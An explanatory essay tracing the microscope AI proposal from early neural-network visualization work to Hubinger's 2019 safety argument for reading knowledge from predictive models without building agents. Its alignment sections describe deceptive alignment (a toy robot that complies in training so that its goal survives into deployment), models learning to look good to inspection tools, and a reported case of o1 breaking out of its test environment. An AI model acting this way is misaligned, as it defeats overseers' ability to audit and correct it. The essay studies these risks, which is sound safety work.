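# Microscope AI: where the proposal came from and the case for it

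## What is microscope AI, and what must a reader know first?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a machine learning model without using its outputs or letting it act. People train a model to predict some body of data, inspect its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and use that knowledge in their own decisions.

The name "microscope AI" reached a wider AI safety readership in 2019 through the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In it, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described, as he understood them, the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes inside; older texts call its methods transparency tools. Olah and Hubinger used the name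 for an alternative to building AI systems that act in the world. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a looser and less ambitious sense, for any use of interpretability to discover knowledge in data, whether or not safety is the motive.

### What training leaves in a model

A learning algorithm sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by searching for values that score well on an objective function, which measures how well the model does. Programmers choose the algorithm and the objective function but don't set the parameters by hand. For prediction, the score usually depends on how far the model's predictions are from the recorded data. A model that predicts new cases well must have captured some regularity in the data, which can only be stored in its parameters.

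Linear regression shows this on a small scale. Here are four houses, with invented sizes and prices:

| Size (square meters) | Price (thousand euros) | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 202 | outskirts |
| 80 | 254 | outskirts |
| 100 | 326 | center |
| 120 | 378 | center |

Suppose the model ignores location and has the form price = a + b × size. Training picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The average size is 90 and the average price is 290. We get b by multiplying each house's deviation from the average size by its deviation from the average price, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared size deviations, which gives 6,000 / 2,000 = 3. Then a = 290 − 3 × 90 = 20. The model's predictions for the four houses are 200, 260, 320 and 380, which are off by 2, 6, 6 and 2.

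The value of b shows that an extra square meter in this market is associated with a price about 3,000 euros higher. Anyone can learn this by reading b, without using the model to predict the price of any house.

If the model can also use location, the best fit becomes price = 46 + 2.6 × size, plus 20 for a house in the center. It matches all four prices exactly, which is unsurprising with three adjustable numbers and only four houses. The price per square meter falls to 2,600 euros because the larger houses in the table are also in the better location, and the first model's figure of 3,000 included some of the effect of location. Reading 3,000 off the first model was correct, but it was a poor estimate of what an extra square meter is worth. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) raises the same problem for neural networks: interpretability research interprets the model, and nothing in ordinary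 training forces the model to mirror the mechanisms of the world. People therefore still need to check what they read out of a model against the world.

### Features, circuits and representations

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units, or neurons. In a typical image network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and passes the result on if it is positive. The weights are the network's parameters. An image or a sentence fed into the network produces a pattern of values in each layer, and this pattern is the network's representation of that input.

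A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A circuit is a group of features, and the weights between them, that performs a recognizable computation.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied these in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves at one particular angle. Each takes its input mainly from cruder line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so the neuron in effect responds to a matching tangent at every point along it. To test this account, the researchers set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the copy behaved much like the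 original. Deeper in the network, a car detector responds to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part, so its weights hold a fact about cars much as b holds a fact about house prices.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that deep networks can encode non-linear relationships and learn their own variables from very large collections of mixed data. A regression can capture only straight-line relationships between variables that a person chose beforehand. They argue that when an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, such as protein structure prediction, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. The inference is reasonable, though a network might also do better by combining thousands of weak cues that specialists would recognize individually. A network's methods can surprise people even on simple tasks.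 Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

None of this is as easy to read as b. The regression coefficient has a label and a unit, euros per square meter, because a person chose the variables. A large network has an enormous number of weights, and the neurons they connect have no labels. Many of those neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

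Olah and colleagues traced part of the trouble to what they named superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also detect other things. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still separate the two, and the network needs fewer neurons. It also helps that, although a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

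Researchers therefore have to find the right parts of a network before they can say what any part does. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as reverse engineering the algorithms inside neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues break it into three steps: split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. People often do this to audit or control an AI system, but microscope AI depends on a further purpose, learning from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes this purpose, noting that a network trained on chess or Go may find solutions that its developers did not or could not anticipate.

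### Predictive models and agents

A predictive model is trained to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the label of an image. Its score depends on how well its predictions match existing data, which those predictions do not change.

An agent chooses actions for their effects on the world. Developers usually train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts in an environment and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to increase its expected total reward. For example, a program moving through a maze might receive a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Each step changes where the program is and what it can do next, so training favors steps that lead to reward later.

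The boundary is less firm than these definitions suggest. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model might acquire agency by imitating an agent, such as a human. Human writing is largely a record of people pursuing their goals, so a model trained to predict it might acquire agency this way. Developers also turn predictors into agents on purpose. Most chat assistants are first trained to predict the next word and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The term "predictive model" describes what the training rewards, which doesn't guarantee how the model works internally.

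### Reading a model and querying it

Querying a model means giving it an input and taking its output. Given a house of 90 square meters, for example, the first regression model returns 290,000 euros. Reading that model means looking at b.

Oracle AI and tool AI respond to people's queries with answers or other information, but don't act on it themselves. Microscope AI also leaves action to others. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah explains the difference with Google Translate. Google Translate is like an oracle or tool because it takes a sentence and returns a translation. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that the translation system implicitly contains. To translate well, a system has to learn, for instance, which neighboring words determine the meaning of an ambiguous one, and how the word order of one language maps onto that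 of another. Someone using Google Translate sees only the translation, but a linguist with a good enough microscope could study this knowledge directly, without having to translate anything.

The same network could serve in both ways, so "microscope" refers to how people use a model, not to a special kind of network. In the 2019 post, either a human in the loop or some automated process could apply the findings, whereas Hubinger wrote in 2020 of knowledge that would guide human decisions.

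### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Outer alignment concerns the objective that the developers train for. Hubinger asks whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize that objective, if training produced one. If developers rewarded a model for ideas that people approve of, a model that excelled at this might produce ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. The training would have worked perfectly, but the developers would have chosen the wrong objective, because they rewarded approval when they wanted quality.

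Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" always earn the same reward, so training cannot favor one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may then skillfully head for the objects. The agent can end up with a different objective even if the training objective is exactly what the developers wanted.

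Hubinger and colleagues treat inner alignment as a question about models that have goals in a strict sense. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behavior alone is not enough to show that something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, for example a network that predicts the results of several possible plans and picks the plan with the best result. ("Mesa" is their counterpart to "meta".) The learning algorithm searches through parameters for a model that scores well on the training objective, and that model then searches through plans for one that scores well on its own objective.

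The paper uses evolution as an analogy but cautions readers not to rely on it too heavily. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains, which make plans of their own. People pursue food, company and comfort, and some choose not to have children, which is a very poor strategy for genetic fitness.

Deceptive alignment occurs when a mesa-optimizer whose goal differs from the training objective behaves well in training so that training will not change it. In the 2019 paper's toy example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes. The first two are training and the last three are deployment, when developers put the finished model to use. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in training, the learning algorithm replaces its goal with A, and it reaches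 B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three deployment episodes. A robot that knows these rules and plans ahead will therefore go to A during training.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, the strategy makes sense only under three conditions. The model's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The model must understand, to some degree, that a process is selecting it and what that process selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They presented this in 2019 as a hypothetical. If the conditions hold, the robot makes the same moves in the two training episodes as a robot whose goal really is A, so developers who watch only its behavior can't tell the difference.

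## How did neural networks come to be seen as instruments for studying data?

A few researchers proposed using neural networks to study data several years before anyone connected the idea with AI safety. They worked on data visualization and user interfaces, and wanted to help people understand data that was too large or complicated to make sense of directly.

### Olah's telescope

*Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) described how to draw the representations inside neural networks as maps. The numbers in each representation can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, so Olah used dimensionality reduction to arrange the points on a flat map. The method he used most, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point close to its neighbors. The map's axes have no meaning, and viewers can learn only from which points are close together.

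Olah tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image consists of 784 numbers. The different digits were tangled together on a map of the raw images, but formed much clearer groups on a map of the representation in a trained network's hidden layer. The network had been trained to tell digits apart, so its representation emphasized the differences that matter for that task. Olah concluded that people can often see the structure of data more easily in a network's representation than in the data itself.

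His largest example was a map of Wikipedia. Three Google researchers, Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado, had trained a network that learned a vector, or list of numbers, for every English article. The network used these vectors to predict which words a text contains, so articles with similar content received similar vectors. Olah used t-SNE to plot a random sample of the articles. Most fell into a few large areas: sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports area surprised him until he noticed that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. Within the large areas he found smaller groups, such as tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins.

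These are facts about Wikipedia, and Olah found them without using the network to predict any words. He called the map a proof of concept and said it was possibly not very useful.

Olah compared this kind of work to looking through a telescope. People learn something about a telescope by watching how it magnifies the night sky, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. He thought a map of a representation similarly teaches people about the network and at least as much about the data. He added that people looking through a good telescope stop noticing it, while a scratch on the lens is easy to see. He thought this explained why people learn about the network itself mainly when it does something unexpected or when they compare it with another network.

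In one example, Olah looked at a network that translated English into French in two stages. The first stage turned the English sentence into a single vector, and the second wrote the French sentence from that vector. When Olah mapped the vectors, he found that the sentences were grouped mostly by their first word. He suggested two reasons. The network had to produce the first French word next, and that word might also be the hardest, because the network could use the words it had already translated to help with the later ones. Both reasons have more to do with this network's design than with English or French.

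But the comparison with a scratch has a weakness. People recognize a scratch on a telescope's lens because they know roughly what the sky looks like. They have no such expectations about unfamiliar data, so they could easily mistake a flaw in the network for a discovery.

Comparing several networks helps with this, and Olah proposed a way to do it. The same network trained twice produces different representations, but some of the differences are trivial, such as two neurons swapping places or the whole representation being rotated. Olah therefore ignored the coordinates and, for each network, made a table of the distances between its representations of each pair of data points. Swapping neurons or rotating the representation leaves these distances unchanged. If two networks have similar tables, they treat the same data points as similar. A pattern that appears in many networks is less likely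 to be an accident of one training run, though the networks can still share an error if they all learned from the same faulty data.

Olah also made a stronger claim, that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on. He argued for it in a footnote about support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. People sometimes ask why researchers don't use these instead of neural networks, since they are easier to understand. Olah answered that people understand support vector machines but not visual recognition. If these machines could recognize objects in photographs, people would understand visual recognition too, so he concluded that the machines can't do it. He said he was serious about this argument but didn't mean it as a proof.

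"Understand" has two senses in the argument. Someone can know how support vector machines work in general without knowing what a particular one has learned from a million photographs. Microscope AI relies on a narrower and more convincing version of the claim, which refers only to understanding a particular trained model. A person who could explain, step by step, how a network gets from pixels to the label "dog" would know which visible properties distinguish dogs from other things, at least in the training photographs.

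In the essay, Olah also quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. The interface designer Bret Victor had replied that people build tools, like microscopes and telescopes, to adapt such things to human senses and minds. Olah pointed out that this is easy for microscopes and telescopes, because very small and very distant objects look enough like ordinary ones for human vision to cope with them. Most data doesn't resemble anything people can see, and turning it directly into a picture loses nearly everything, much like reducing a photograph to its average color. He hoped that neural networks could first put the data into a form closer to what people can grasp.

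He expected machine learning to move on from images, sounds and text, which people already understand, to data that they don't. People could then use the networks to help them understand that data, or leave it entirely to computers.

### What a model learned from 50,000 fonts

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, approached the subject through the history of computing. The first electronic computers calculated artillery tables and simulated explosions. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed a different use, in which people would extend their own ability to solve problems by working with computers interactively. This program, intelligence augmentation, influenced the designers of personal computers. It often competed with AI research for money and talent, because AI researchers mostly wanted machines to take over whole tasks. Carter and Nielsen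 wanted to combine the two by using AI to invent new tools for human thought.

Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. It uses a generative model, meaning a model that produces new examples of some kind of data. James Wexler trained the model on more than 50,000 fonts that another programmer had collected from the web. The model turns 40 numbers, called latent variables, into the 4,096 pixel values of a 64-by-64 image of a letter. Training adjusted the model's parameters until, for each font in the collection, some choice of latent variables produced a close copy.

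Forty numbers are about one hundredth of 4,096, so the model can't copy each letter pixel by pixel and has to use regularities that many fonts share. It can produce plausible fonts that weren't in the collection, though it makes mistakes, such as often leaving the tail off the capital Q.

To make a font bolder, the tool needs to know which change in the latent variables corresponds to boldness. The user supplies some bold fonts and some that are not bold. The tool averages the latent variables of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

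bolding vector = average of the bold fonts − average of the non-bold fonts

new font = old font + t × bolding vector

The number t controls how bold the result is. In an invented example with two latent variables instead of 40, if the bold fonts average (0.9, 0.2) and the others (0.3, 0.4), the bolding vector is (0.6, −0.2). A font at (0.1, 0.5) with t = 0.5 moves to (0.4, 0.4), and the model turns this into a bolder letter. The real tool uses a slightly more complicated form of addition because all its latent vectors must have the same length.

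Carter and Nielsen found that when their tool makes a capital A bolder, it mostly preserves the enclosed space at the top. A simpler program that added pixels around the letter's edges would soon fill this space in. Their tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the strokes more slowly on the inside than on the outside. It also keeps the letter at roughly the same height. Professional designers do these things too, and preserving the enclosed space makes letters easier to read. The model learned these rules from the fonts it was trained on, without anyone programming them.

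This is a good example of a model acquiring knowledge that its developers didn't give it. It's a weaker example of people learning from a model, because type designers already knew the rule. Carter and Nielsen also noticed the rule by looking at the letters the tool produced, because they needed these outputs to see what their change to the internal representation meant. They acknowledged that the rule was only implicit in the model, and that a better system would find such principles and show them to the user.

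The method also has technical limits. Strong bolding gives letters rough edges and makes their serifs disappear. Designers also use different rules to bold fonts with and without serifs, so there is little reason to expect one vector to work for both. Carter and Nielsen thought better methods would replace these vectors within a few years, but people would still want tools of this kind.

Carter and Nielsen likened generative models to scientific theories, which also replace a great many variables with a few. A piece of matter may contain 10²³ molecules, but physicists can describe much of its behavior with its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. A good theory may also lead to discoveries. In 1924, physicists used thermodynamics and statistical mechanics to predict a new phase of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate. Carter and Nielsen wondered whether people might discover cubism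 by exploring a model trained on paintings from before cubism. They said this was beyond the models of 2017.

The likeness holds for compression but is weaker for explanation. Physicists can define temperature, measure it, and state how it relates to pressure. The font model's 40 variables, like a network's neurons, have no labels. A compact description can therefore predict well without explaining anything to the people who use it.

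Carter and Nielsen also distinguished two views of what computers are for. In the first, people outsource their thinking to computers, for example to predict tomorrow's temperature or find the best move in a game of Go. The most ambitious version is an oracle that solves problems better than people can. In the second, computers change how people think. Descartes did this without a computer in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry in algebra and gave mathematicians new ways to reason about both. A designer who uses the font tool for long enough may start to think in terms of its operations. Olah's later comparison between Google Translate and a microscope for studying its linguistic knowledge relies on much the same distinction, although Carter and Nielsen were thinking mostly of artists, designers and scientists.

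### The world and the sample

The same technique works on photographs of faces. Subtracting the average of unsmiling faces from the average of smiling ones gives a smile vector, and adding it to a face should make the person smile. According to Carter and Nielsen, Tom White, who had worked with such vectors, observed that in some models the smile vector also made faces look more feminine. In the training photographs, women were smiling more often than men.

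For example, suppose there are 100 smiling faces, 60 of them women, and 100 unsmiling faces, 40 of them women. Suppose also that one latent variable is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Its average is 0.6 among the smiling faces and 0.4 among the others, so the smile vector raises it by 0.2. The vector mixes up smiling with being a woman, just as the first house-price model mixed up size with location. We can remove the effect by subtracting the average for unsmiling women from the average for smiling women, doing the same for men, and averaging the two results. The new smile vector leaves this variable unchanged.

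To make this correction, someone has to suspect the problem and know which faces are women's. Carter and Nielsen warned that finding such biases takes careful auditing, and that nobody yet knew how to make sure an audit had found them all.

The smile vector was accurate about the photographs, but it couldn't be used to tell whether women smile more in general, smile more when someone photographs them, or were more likely to end up in this collection if they were smiling. Each of these would produce the same pattern in the data. Testing the model on more photographs from the same source wouldn't help, since those photographs would probably have the same pattern.

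The rule about enclosed space also came from a sample, a collection of existing fonts. People have better grounds for believing it because letters are harder to read when their holes close up, a reason that doesn't depend on the collection. Anyone can test this by printing some letters and asking people to read them. For a pattern that nobody already knows, the model can supply the hypothesis, but the support has to come from an explanation, an experiment or data collected in a different way.

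Sometimes people want to study the sample itself. In 2015 Olah gave an example using word vectors that researchers at Stanford had trained on Wikipedia. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a direction, and Olah looked at which words lay furthest along it. He found words to do with the military, leadership and sports at the masculine end, and words to do with reproduction, romance, health care and entertainment at the feminine end. He stressed that this reflected the culture that produced the text, and that news articles or 19th-century novels would give different results. The lists are informative about how people write on Wikipedia, but they would be poor evidence about what men and women are like. Olah hoped that sociologists might find the method useful.

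### Looking at features directly

A map shows which inputs a network treats as similar, but not which properties they share. Another line of work at Google, which began with DeepDream in 2015, tried to make pictures of the features themselves. Google Research's *Inceptionism* describes how researchers gave a network a picture and changed the picture to strengthen whatever the network detected in it. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the changes made it look more like one, which strengthened the network's response, until a detailed bird appeared. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so the clouds filled with animals. These images were an early sign of how strongly the training data affects what people find inside a network.

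In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the technique to individual neurons. They started with an image of random noise, calculated how to change each pixel to make a chosen neuron respond more strongly, changed the image slightly, and repeated the last two steps thousands of times. The finished image shows something that the neuron responds to very strongly. Training photographs that activate the neuron are also useful, but they contain many other things. If a neuron responds to a texture that usually occurs on dogs, most of these photographs will show dogs, while an image built from noise can show the texture without the dog.

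A single image can also mislead. For one neuron, the method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images that had to differ from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. The training photographs that activated the neuron supported this, since one showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to several kinds of balls, and a third to cats, foxes and cars.

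The pictures also depend on the method that produces them. Without restrictions, the result is mostly meaningless noise that happens to activate the neuron. The researchers reduced this noise by repeatedly shifting, rotating and resizing the image as they optimized it, so that only patterns that activated the neuron throughout would remain. Other researchers had used a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result looking natural. This gives the most realistic pictures, but the viewer can no longer tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding on its own.

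Feature visualization alone did not show what a feature contributes to the network's decision. To find this out, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined it with other methods in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They first replaced each neuron's number with a picture. In Google's announcement of the work, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained that even experts learn little from hearing that neuron 538 fired slightly, whereas "the floppy ear detector fired" means something to anyone. They compared the result to an MRI scan of a network.

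The researchers estimated how much a neuron contributed to an answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. In an invented example, a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 2 and each additional unit would add 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever", so its estimated contribution is 1. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant, which is only approximately true in a deep network. The researchers used it because it was simple, and said that nobody had yet found a clearly correct method.

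The researchers preferred pictures to verbal labels because words can miss what a network has learned. InceptionV1, the network they studied, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. The label "floppy ear" hides these differences. Other features may be familiar to the eye but have no name, like the column of glittering light where the sun strikes rippling water. The researchers expected that some might be entirely new to people. These would be the most valuable to find but also the hardest to recognize, since a picture alone isn't enough to identify an unfamiliar feature.

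All these methods start from particular neurons or images. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out to give an overview of a whole layer. They ran one million training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the pattern of neuron activity at one random position in each image. They arranged these patterns on a flat map with similar patterns close together, much as Olah had arranged Wikipedia articles. Then they laid a grid over the map, averaged the patterns in each cell, and used feature visualization to draw a picture of each average. On the atlas, animal heads lie in one region, and fur, legs, sand and water follow one another across the map.

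Comparing layers let the researchers follow how the network builds a category. In a middle layer, windows, cranes and water are the main evidence for "fireboat". The windows are even stronger evidence for "streetcar", and the water helps to separate the two. These are facts about how fireboats and streetcars appear in photographs, but people already knew them.

The atlas also revealed mistakes the network could make. The researchers noticed that one of the patterns counting towards "great white shark" looked like the stitching on a baseball. The network was apparently using the same detector for red stitching and for the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to great white shark. Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, changed the answer to the intended one about two times in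 five. With the best size and the best of the four corners for each photograph, this rose to about half. The researchers had used the atlas to predict how the network would fail, which is good evidence that it showed something real about the network.

That finding was about the network, because sharks have nothing to do with baseballs. Other findings were about the sample of photographs. Noodles made the network more likely to label a picture "wok" and less likely to label it "frying pan", which the researchers attributed to noodles appearing more often in woks in the training photographs. The people in the atlas all had similar skin colors, and the researchers suspected that this also came from the choice of photographs. A reader who didn't already know about sharks, woks and people would have had trouble telling these findings from facts about the world.

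An atlas shows only the patterns that occur in the sampled images, and its layout can change considerably with the settings of the mapping method. It also does not show how the network combines features. In MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who took no part in the study, called the atlas a useful step but of limited value for now. He thought networks were growing faster than researchers' ability to interpret them.

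Carter, Armstrong and colleagues proposed using atlases to study data as well as to check networks. An unfamiliar collection of images could be run through a trained network, and the atlas would summarize what the collection contains, as a histogram summarizes a set of numbers. They also imagined artists painting with a palette of learned concepts. They drew on Olah's 2015 essay and Carter and Nielsen's 2017 essay for the more general idea that people could use a network's representations as tools.

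By 2019, researchers could see much of what an image network had learned, but most of it was already known to people. Olah said that year that he had learned more from a model than he ever needed to about telling kinds of dogs apart, though dog experts presumably knew this already.

### Where the name came from

When Hubinger presented microscope AI to AI safety researchers in November 2019, Olah gave much of the credit to others. He said Nick Cammarata, his coauthor on *Zoom In*, had coined the term, and that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea.

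Olah had already thanked Nielsen in the 2015 essay for making him take interactive visualization seriously, and had said that the passage on Hamming and Victor owed a particular debt to Nielsen. Carter later worked with Olah on both *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and the activation atlases. The idea therefore grew out of several years of exchange within a small group and has no single inventor. Neither the 2015 nor the 2017 essay presents it as a way to avoid building dangerous agents.

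Microscope AI can be confused with OpenAI Microscope, a public website that OpenAI released in April 2020. The site has pictures of the neurons in eight image networks that researchers often study (the announcement also gives the number as nine). InfoQ (2020) reported that it also shows photographs that make each neuron respond strongly. Each neuron has its own link, so when a researcher claims that a neuron detects cars, others can check within seconds. Carter, Cammarata and Olah contributed to the site.

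The website OpenAI Microscope got its name because it puts neural networks under a metaphorical microscope, according to The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020). Its purpose was to help researchers study the networks themselves, whereas microscope AI uses a network as an instrument for studying whatever its training data describes. The site could still help people build such an instrument, since they need to understand a network before they can trust what it shows them about the data.

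## How did a way of studying data become an argument about AI safety?

Hubinger set out the safety argument for microscope AI in his November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah had thought a good deal about how interpretability could make advanced AI safer, but hadn't written most of it down. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with him, and warned readers that everything in it was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In the comments, Olah called it a "pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. He added that he spoke only for himself, and that some researchers who shared his interest in interpretability would disagree with him about safety and strategy. The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah thought in 2019, though some of the wording and emphasis must be Hubinger's.

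### Four uses for interpretability

Hubinger listed four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, starting with the one Olah considered most important.

1. **Auditing.** Before deploying a model, developers could inspect what it has learned. If it has learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, like the maze agent that looks for red objects instead of doors, they could throw it away and train another. This should work as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the people inspecting it. Olah's team practiced on networks that a colleague had secretly altered.
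2. **Deliberate design.** Machine learning researchers mostly try many changes and keep those that raise a score. If they understood why a model works, they could choose changes for a reason and foresee failures. Olah also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyze a bridge's structure, they will worry about any bridge that nobody has analyzed.
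3. **Feedback on process.** Developers could reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The danger is that the model learns to look good to the inspection tools while it works in some other way.
4. **Microscopes.** People could learn from a model's internals and never build an agent.

Auditing, deliberate design and feedback could all make agents safer, whereas a microscope would replace agents, so people would have to give up whatever only agents can do. Using a microscope also requires more from interpretability. An auditor can help by finding a single dangerous flaw, but someone who wants to learn how a disease works needs a detailed and correct account of what the model knows about it.

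Olah made the difference in difficulty clearer in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. In the best case he could imagine, researchers would understand a powerful model completely, and an even better version of that success would give them a microscope. If they fell short, they might still tell whether a model was being manipulative, or at least catch some problems some of the time. Microscopes had come last of the four uses in 2019 because Olah thought they were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other three.

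He also liked microscope AI for a reason that had little to do with accidents. He told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine a future in which AI was safe and people lived happily in a world they no longer understood, and that he found this sad. Microscope AI would let people understand more as AI improved.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Hubinger made the argument in a few paragraphs and left one premise implicit. It runs roughly as follows:

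1. Agents carry special dangers.
2. The AI safety community has accepted that people must build them anyway.
3. Nothing compels anyone to build them.
4. Much of what people want from advanced AI is knowledge that would guide their own actions.
5. People can get this knowledge by reading a predictive model.

Therefore, people could have much of the benefit of advanced AI without building agents.

Hubinger supported the claim about danger only in a footnote, where he wrote that agents seem much more prone to mesa-optimization. Olah added in the comments that systems trained with reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained on data alone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later example in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

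These points support the claim that predictive models are comparatively safe, which is weaker than the claim that they are safe. The writer Gwern observes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that GPT-3 could imitate agents well, although it had learned only by predicting text. Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about what would make a microscope AI safe.

The claim that the safety community had accepted agents overstates the history. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Nick Bostrom discussed oracles at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Many people in the field knew these proposals and doubted that such systems would stay safe.

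*Tools want to become agents* gives one reason for doubt. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI itself is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. This argument applies to systems that people ask for plans. Users of microscope AI don't ask it for plans, although they might still conclude by themselves that they should let it act. Hubinger's claim is easier to defend if he meant that the community had paid little attention to AI that people would use without relying on its answers.

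He named one exception to the general acceptance of agents, Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*. It describes a future in which many AI systems provide separate services, such as translation or engineering design, and some of these services develop new ones. Together they could do everything people want from a single general agent, so there would be little practical reason to build one. Drexler and Olah both rejected the idea that advanced AI has to be a general agent, but people would use Drexler's services for their outputs, and some of those services are agents with limited tasks.

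The two also differed about transparency. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that people would be able to see inside future systems. He relied instead on controlling what information each system receives, what its developers train it to do, and how it connects to other systems. His proposal could therefore still work if interpretability failed badly enough to make microscope AI impossible. However, he thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

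No law compels anyone to build agents, so developers could choose not to, but one developer's refusal does not by itself stop its competitors. Hubinger noted that the safety community already talked a lot about avoiding races in which everyone cuts corners. If developers can agree to restrain themselves in other ways, they might also agree to hold back on agents, but that takes coordination as well as a better idea.

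The implicit premise that people mostly want knowledge holds much better for some purposes than others. Drexler's examples of what people might want from AI include driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient and proving a theorem. New knowledge about materials could help someone design a spacecraft, but a passenger crossing town needs something to steer the car, which knowledge about traffic can't do. The premise is most convincing in science, where people often have the means to act but don't know what to do. For example, if researchers knew what caused Alzheimer's disease, they could run trials of a treatment.

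People can read knowledge from a predictive model only if the model has learned it and they can find it. Daniel Filan, who reviewed *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* about a year after it appeared, suggested Go as a test. Players had had access to very strong open-source programs for a couple of years. They had changed their minds about which corner sequences were good for which side based on the programs' outputs, and they reviewed their games using the programs' estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

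Nobody even knew whether the programs had discovered the mathematics of the late endgame. This is the one part of Go with a satisfactory mathematical theory, so researchers would know what to look for. Filan couldn't tell whether the approach had failed or hardly anyone had tried it. His example is only weak evidence that microscopes don't work, but it shows that people can learn a great deal from a model's answers, so a microscope has to offer something they can't get more easily by asking.

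### Why agents would probably win

Olah cited Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to explain why microscopes were unlikely to compete, and said he mostly agreed with it. Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agents for economic reasons and because agents can become more intelligent.

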